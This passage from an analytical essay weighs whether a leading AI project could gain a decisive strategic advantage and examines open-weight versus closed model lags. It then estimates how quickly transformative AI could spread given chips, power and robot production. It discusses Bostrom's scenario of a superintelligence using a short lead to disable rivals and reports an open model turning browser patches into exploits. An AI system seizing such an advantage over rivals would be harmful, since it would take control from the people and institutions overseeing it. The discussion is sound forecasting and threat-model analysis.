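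The gaps also apply only to the most determined rival, and other countries took longer. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. China first put a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. A leader can therefore lose its monopoly within months and still be decades ahead of most countries.

Bostrom suggests that mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison with AI, because using them requires no new factories. Public-key cryptography, for example, lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics published two of the main ideas behind it in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s but kept them secret, so nobody outside could have measured their lead at the time.

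### How a short lead could become decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Whether a lead is that large depends on how fast the technology is improving. If leader and follower improve at the same steady rate, then

leader's advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is 2^(6/24), or about 1.2, times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2⁶, or 64, times as capable. At the slower rate, even a 49-month lead, as long as the United States' lead with the atomic bomb, would make the leader only about four times as capable. At the faster rate, a two-month lead would give the same advantage.

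The advantage can be even larger if progress speeds up along the way. Bostrom imagines a project that takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. The leader's AI takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which it drives most of its own improvement and progresses much faster. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, while the follower reaches the crossover only in month 15. Bostrom argues that the leader could use the three months in between to disable its rivals for good.

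The last step, in which the leader uses its advantage to stop rivals, is the most doubtful. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to prevent others from building their own, although some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, proposed threatening the Soviet Union or attacking it first. It also had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, so its monopoly gave it less of an advantage than it might seem. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. That is possible, but we can't test it with the nuclear case.

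### Why leaders usually share

Paul Christiano replied to Bostrom in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He argued that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it is worth more when more people use it. A group that keeps the technology to itself has to do further research with its own small staff, and the rest of the world eventually overtakes it. Grace gives the example that a lone inventor of writing would have gained little from hoarding it.

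Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it as productive as a group spending $10 trillion, still a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. By the formula above, a 10,000-fold advantage requires a lead of almost 27 years if capability doubles every two years, or about 13 months if it doubles every month.

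The 10,000-fold figure also assumes a small team. A laboratory that spent $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold rise to reach the same $10 trillion, so with monthly doublings it would need a lead of under seven months. One reader objected that a project would not have to match the whole economy, because controlling the main armies might be enough. Christiano thought a very rich AI company was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's, but accepted that a sudden and surprising jump in capability could change this.

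Hanson also expects modest gains for the first mover. *Outside View of Singularity* argues that the first to enter each new growth mode have gained less than in the one before, for three reasons:

- **Fewer generations pass before others catch up.** If a lead lasts a fixed share of the economy's doubling time, faster growth leaves less time for the leader's descendants to multiply. With 25-year generations, one doubling took about 9,000 generations in the foraging era, 36 in the farming era and less than one in the industrial era.
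- **Information travels more easily.** Animals that can't share a useful trait spread it only by displacing others. People can copy a neighbour's idea and stay where they are.
- **Economies depend on each other more.** Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, because they traded and shared ideas. Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

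Hanson concludes that an AI in someone's basement is very unlikely to take over the world. But the British example is less reassuring for countries outside the leading group, because non-Western incomes fell much further behind Western ones after 1820. The reason based on generations could also fail for AI, since a company can copy a trained model in seconds. Hanson acknowledges that it depends on generation times and considers the other two reasons more robust.

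### Could a leader avoid sharing?

A reader of Hanson's essay objected that AI is harder to copy than farming or industry. Foragers could watch a farmer plant seeds, and a rival manufacturer could take a machine apart, but someone who uses an AI model on a company's server sees only its answers. The company can therefore sell its technology worldwide without revealing how it works, which weakens Christiano's link between selling a technology and sharing it.

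Rivals can still train their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation. They can also hire the company's staff, read published research or steal the model itself. Even just knowing that something is possible lets them invest in it with more confidence.

AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that one group could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump. A secretive leader can use everything its rivals publish as well as its own discoveries, so it can stay ahead without doing more research than all of them combined. The essay acknowledges that no country gained such a lead in the Industrial Revolution, when several leading powers kept each other in check.

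A whole country might also outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size stays the same. But suppose each follows Roodman's formula, in which larger economies grow at a higher percentage rate, with B at 0.55 and no ideas crossing the border. If one starts twice as large as the other, then by the time the larger has grown 100-fold, the smaller has grown only sixfold, and the larger is 33 times its size.

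The assumption that ideas don't cross the border is crucial. One argument for it is that human engineers would still take months to copy a new product, even if AI produced new designs 100 times as fast as before. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. But a follower with slightly older AI could use it to speed up the copying. The leading country would also need foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Those suppliers could demand a share of the gains, and their governments could tax any factories built on their territory. AI companies would also profit from selling abroad, so a country would probably outgrow the rest only if its government restricted trade or the AI could quickly replace foreign suppliers.

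### How long leads in AI have lasted

Open-weight models provide the best evidence on how quickly others catch up. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify a copy. The lag is the time between a closed model, whose weights stay private, first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

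OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Two years later Meta released OPT-175B, a model of similar size and ability, to researchers who applied for it. The table's lags for individual models since then come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and are based on an index that combines several tests. The averages come from Epoch AI's 2025 analysis and 2026 update. The task-length figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

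| Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | OPT-175B with GPT-3 | About 23 months |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, at release | 71 days |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, at release | 130 days |
| October 2025 | Average of leading open models | 3 months |
| January–May 2026 | Average of leading open models | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks models can complete | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
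| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, at release | 175 days |

The lag fell substantially after GPT-3 but has shown no clear trend since 2024. The early figure overstates OpenAI's lead over its closest rivals. Google's DeepMind finished training a comparable model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but did not announce it for another year.

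Extrapolating the recent lags is risky. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Doubleword, June 2026) fitted a line to one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. The forecast was partly a joke, and the post warned that other benchmarks did not support it. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind.

That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Between releases, the lag grows by a day every day, so measuring it only on release dates makes open models look closer than they usually are. Benchmarks may also make them look closer than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

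The longer lag in cybersecurity matters because the skill has military uses. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute. But a follower can be dangerous without matching the leader. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

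Having a model's weights also doesn't mean being able to make the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. The lag therefore measures how soon anyone can run a capable model without permission, and how far the few companies that trained it are behind the leader.

The leader's closest rivals are usually other closed laboratories. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 156, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had 152. The margins of error for the three closed models overlap, so it isn't certain which company was ahead.

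### Models that laboratories hold back

These lags are all between public models, but laboratories often use stronger models internally before releasing them. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated the gap at Anthropic from a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on the chart's index. Epoch AI equates 8 points on its own index with about four months, so 5 points would be about two and a half months if the two indices have similar scales.

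Adding this to the 93 days for public models suggests that the best open model is between five and six months behind the best internal one. The estimate is rough because the two gaps cover different dates and the internal gap comes from a single company.

The gap between laboratories' internal models and the ones they release could widen. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees worry some models are too dangerous ever to release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives commercial reasons for holding models back. Preparing a model for the public requires safeguards, legal work and extra training, which take staff away from building its successor. A company that expects to reach superintelligence soon may also care less about this year's sales. Patel proposes requiring laboratories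 to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a better one.

Progress may also be speeding up, in which case a lead of the same number of months would mean a larger gap in capability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes the main results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the figure fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

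Even so, current leads are far from decisive by Christiano's standard. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model with a 5.5-month lead can handle tasks twice as long. If task length doubled every month instead, the same lead would let it handle tasks about 45 times as long. Forecasters should therefore track the doubling time as closely as the lag, and be more cautious about any estimate once laboratories stop releasing models close to their best.

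## Estimating how long transformative AI would take to reach the world

The time transformative AI would take to reach the world is easier to estimate in parts, because AI could shorten some parts much more than others. It starts when a laboratory first has a capable enough system.

| Part | Past case | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | Months between internal and public AI models | Partly, through faster safety tests, but the company can still choose to wait |
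| Access for most people or firms | ChatGPT, phone games | Only slightly, because users need devices and developers need chips |
| Reorganising work | Electric motors in factories | Yes for design, software and training, much less for law and trust |
| Building chips, power and robots | Wartime factories | Yes for planning, but not much for construction until robots can do it |

The parts can overlap. For example, a company can order chips years before it finishes a model. If two ten-year parts run at the same time, they take ten years in total, and speeding up only one of them doesn't shorten that total.

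### How far AI could speed up its own adoption

Suppose a transition would take 20 years without AI's help. Half of that is integration labour, meaning the work of redesigning jobs, writing software and training staff. The other half is waiting for construction, law and trust. If AI makes the labour ten times as fast, those ten years shrink to one, and the transition takes 11 years. In general:

time = labour ÷ speed-up + waiting

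| Share of the 20 years that is labour | Labour 10 times as fast | Labour 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.4 years | 16.0 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 10.1 years |
| 80% | 5.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 95% | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |

The share of time spent on labour usually matters more than the speed of the AI. When that share is 50%, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up saves less than a year. Raising the share to 80% saves more than five years.

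Nobody has measured the split for AI, and it differs between industries. Labour's share may have been low in the electrification of factories, where owners waited for steam plants to wear out, and is probably higher in offices that rent their software. Energy companies are in between. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a survey for the International Energy Agency (IEA) in which energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using more AI. A capable AI could supply those skills but would do less about the companies' worries over privacy and security.

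Workers also need time to change jobs. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy in which only a limited share of the workforce can adjust each year, 2.6% in the reference case. At that rate, a quarter of all workers would take about ten years to adjust. The paper also tests half that rate, which would take about 19 years, and double, which would take about five.

Waiting times can also grow when other steps speed up. If AI helps developers plan power projects ten times as fast, they may join a longer queue for permits. More than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of projects were already stuck in queues for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. New rules and better grid technology could let up to 1,600 GW connect, so the wait depends partly on policy.

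### How many copies the chips could run

Wide access to a model depends on having enough chips to run it. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run at once on the chips made from 2025 to 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye converted projected memory shipments into a number of chips and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run.

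The summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a figure of 33–171 million agents using the most capable models. Each agent can run all 168 hours of the week, which equals the hours of 4.2 full-time workers. Together, the agents could therefore work the hours of roughly 140–700 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures the world's capacity to run AI agents. If that capacity grows as fast again, the chips installed by the end of 2026 could run roughly 7–37 million agents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A developer with a tenth of the world's computing power at the end of 2026 could run 1–4 million agents if it used its chips for nothing else.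 Those agents would work as many hours as about 3–16 million people, which is a huge staff for one company but less than 1% of the world's workers.

The number of agents also depends heavily on the model. Li and Bye calculate that the 2025–2027 chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. A transformative model might be expensive to run at first and much cheaper a year or two later.

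Working hours are a poor measure of useful work, though. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) puts the number at tens of millions, but only for a narrow set of tasks. Customers may not want so many agents, either. Li and Bye estimate that AI companies would earn $2.6–5.3 trillion a year if they sold just a fifth of the new computing power at current prices. Even if the companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A shortage of suitable work could therefore limit the use of AI at its present level more than a shortage of chips. For a model that could do most jobs, chips would probably be the tighter limit.

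### How fast chips and power are growing

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. This growth will probably slow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too.

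Electricity supply could slow it further. The IEA expects the power used by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At these rates, computing capacity would grow only about 1.7-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4), doubling about every 15 months.

Individual data centers are built quickly. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, although GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to 3.6 years for large sites. In November 2026 the largest was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity at about 1 GW, more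 than the city of San Diego uses on average. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028.

The equipment around the sites can take longer. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf 2026) shows the main bottlenecks on a timeline that runs to six years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory, and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Some American developers want to avoid the wait for the grid by generating power from gas on site, but they have to wait for turbines.

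Memory and packaging are the tightest limits on making AI chips. The four largest designers of these chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would make the best models more expensive and move everyday users to smaller ones, which would soon match today's best. Most people would then still have access to AI, but not to the system that made it transformative.

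### How fast robots could multiply

AI needs machines as well as software to do physical work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimated how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production was growing.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
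| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most buyers of humanoids want them for research or marketing, so the growth in their numbers is a poor guide to how fast useful ones would spread. Denain and Rivière therefore asked what would happen if humanoids became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand was almost unlimited. New factories would take 6–9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though Western firms could convert a car plant in 6–10 months. Finding workers would not be the main problem, since making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000–120,000 to run them.

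The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry uses any. Production can expand, and Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They compared this with past emergencies such as the Second World War, when the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with massive government funding.

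These figures assume that people run the factories, and they exclude robots that build more robots. *The industrial explosion*, which considers such robots, estimates that AI could first raise physical output about tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers. The tenfold figure comes from workers being twice as productive, organisations running three times as well and twice as many people doing manual work. Robot factories would then take over and could copy themselves about once a year, whereas the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

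AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using government data on what each industry buys from the others. Both estimates describe an economy that has already automated its physical work, so they are useful for the later stages of a transition but can't show how long it would take to reach those stages.

### A century of progress in a decade

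AI could also invent technologies that remove some of these limits. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI can match human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI researchers the world could run grows about 25-fold a year, because models become about ten times as efficient to run and the computing power available to run them rises 2.5-fold. Forethought expects AI research effort to match human effort within two decades, and quite possibly within one. After that, AI would drive the growth in total research effort.

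Research effort has diminishing returns because easy discoveries run out and researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. In Forethought's model, making a century of progress in a decade requires effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. In its conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. That growth is about 17,000 times as large, but it would produce just over 300 years' worth of progress, only about three times as much.

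The most obvious objection is that research requires experiments as well as thought. Compressing a century into a decade means going ten times as fast, which even infinitely fast thinking can't achieve in a field where more than a tenth of the time is unavoidable waiting. Forethought replies that AI could design far better experiments, run more of them at once and replace some with simulations. To allow for the remaining delays, it raises the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, still well below 10 million-fold. But extra thinking helps only if it can make up for missing experiments, and it can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for years.

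Forethought also points out that the pace of progress is an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computing could make up for slow progress in medicine. This is true when counting discoveries, but not necessarily when measuring economic growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* observes that televisions and food became cheap while health care and education did not. People can't replace a doctor with more televisions, so they spend a growing share of their income on sectors that improve slowly, which hold back overall growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies similar reasoning to physical work. In its model, people keep their place in the economy as long as at least one essential physical task remains too expensive to automate.

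Other objections concern AI research itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists bottlenecks that could slow it, including human judgement and computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that smarter models alone can't keep progress accelerating. Models also have to become cheaper to run, because otherwise the number of AIs doing research stays fixed. In a July 2026 report published by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell adds that millions of AI researchers may be hard to use because somebody has to divide up the work and combine the results. Forethought's model already includes some loss from working in parallel, so the dispute is over how large that loss is.

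Forethought's conclusion is plausible for software and mathematics, but much less certain for fields that depend on slow experiments. Even if it is right about all of these fields, it is a forecast of how quickly technologies are invented, not how quickly they spread. Rapid invention could even delay some purchases, since a hospital might put off buying a machine if a much better one is due in six months. Forethought expects human decisions and institutional schedules to lag behind invention.

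### Three worked illustrations

The cases below use illustrative inputs, chosen to show how the parts combine. Each includes six months to two years for release and access to begin, but their end points differ.

**Software that needs only existing devices.** The end point is regular use by half of all people online. By Microsoft's figures, generative AI reached about a quarter of people online in a little over three years. At that pace it would reach half in about seven years, which is the slow value. The fast value is two years, slightly less than generative AI took to reach half of working-age Americans, according to surveys.

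**AI that requires firms to reorganise.** This scenario is complete when half of the office work in a rich country takes place in firms that have rebuilt their work around AI. Without AI's help, this reorganisation would take 10, 15 or 20 years in the fast, middle and slow cases. The slow value is based on computers, which companies used for roughly two decades before seeing large productivity gains. AI makes the reorganisation 10, 5 or 2 times as fast. Law, trust and job changes then add another 3, 6 or 10 years.

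**AI whose effect depends on new physical capital.** The end point is 500 million humanoid robots, enough to do the work of a billion people if each robot does two people's jobs. Manufacturers first need three years to expand. If they then make p robots a year and production doubles every d years, the time to make N robots is

years = d × log₂(1 + 0.69N / (p × d))

In the fast version, production starts at 10 million a year and doubles every year, which gives 5.2 years. The middle version starts at 5 million a year and doubles every two years, which gives 10.3 years. The slow version starts at 3 million and doubles every three years, which gives 15.9 years. Permits and safety rules add no time to the fast version, two years to the middle one and five to the slow one.

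| Illustration | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing devices | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 years | 1 + 4 = 5 years | 2 + 7 = 9 years |
| Reorganised firms | 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5 years | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 years | 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 years |
| New robots | 0.5 + 3 + 5.2 + 0 = about 9 years | 1 + 3 + 10.3 + 2 = about 16 years | 2 + 3 + 15.9 + 5 = about 26 years |

The fast and slow totals each combine inputs that are all fast or all slow, so each total is less likely than any one of its inputs. The totals still aren't hard limits. For instance, the robot case ignores robots that wear out, and a government could ban the software.

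The robot estimate also depends heavily on growth after the first few years. If production stayed at 10 million a year, making 500 million robots would take 50 years. A forecaster should use a doubling time closer to three years, the average across today's types, unless they expect robots to build robots soon, which would justify a shorter one.

### Errors that spoil the estimate

| Error | How it shows |
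|---|---|
| Taking first access for full effect | The forecast ends with a number of users or countries and leaves out how people work |
| Speeding up every part equally | Making AI ten times as fast makes the whole transition ten times as short |
| Adding up parts that overlap | The same method gives far too long a time for past technologies |
| Counting announcements as capacity | The figures come from press releases, with no allowance for cancelled projects |
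| Extending a trend from a tiny base | Within a few years, the forecast exceeds any plausible demand |
| Using one average for unequal countries | The forecast gives a single date for the whole world |

Announced data centre plans can far exceed what gets built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 proposed sites of over 100 megawatts each. The institute expects half of them to be built, and half of those to reach their planned power, so it counts only 25% of the planned total. That is probably a little low, because sites that fall short of their plans will still use some power, but it is much more realistic than counting the full total.

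Humanoid robots show why it is risky to extrapolate growth from a tiny base. If production kept doubling every six months from 16,000 robots in 2025, manufacturers would make about 4 billion in 2034, or one for every two people on Earth.

A world average can fall at a time when AI isn't transforming any country. Suppose AI takes 10 years to transform rich countries, with a fifth of the world's people, and 25 years to transform the rest. The average is 22 years, which is 12 years after the change in rich countries and 3 years before it elsewhere. The hardware for AI is already spread very unevenly. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Separate estimates for groups of countries avoid the problem of a single average and also show which places would have time to learn from the first ones.
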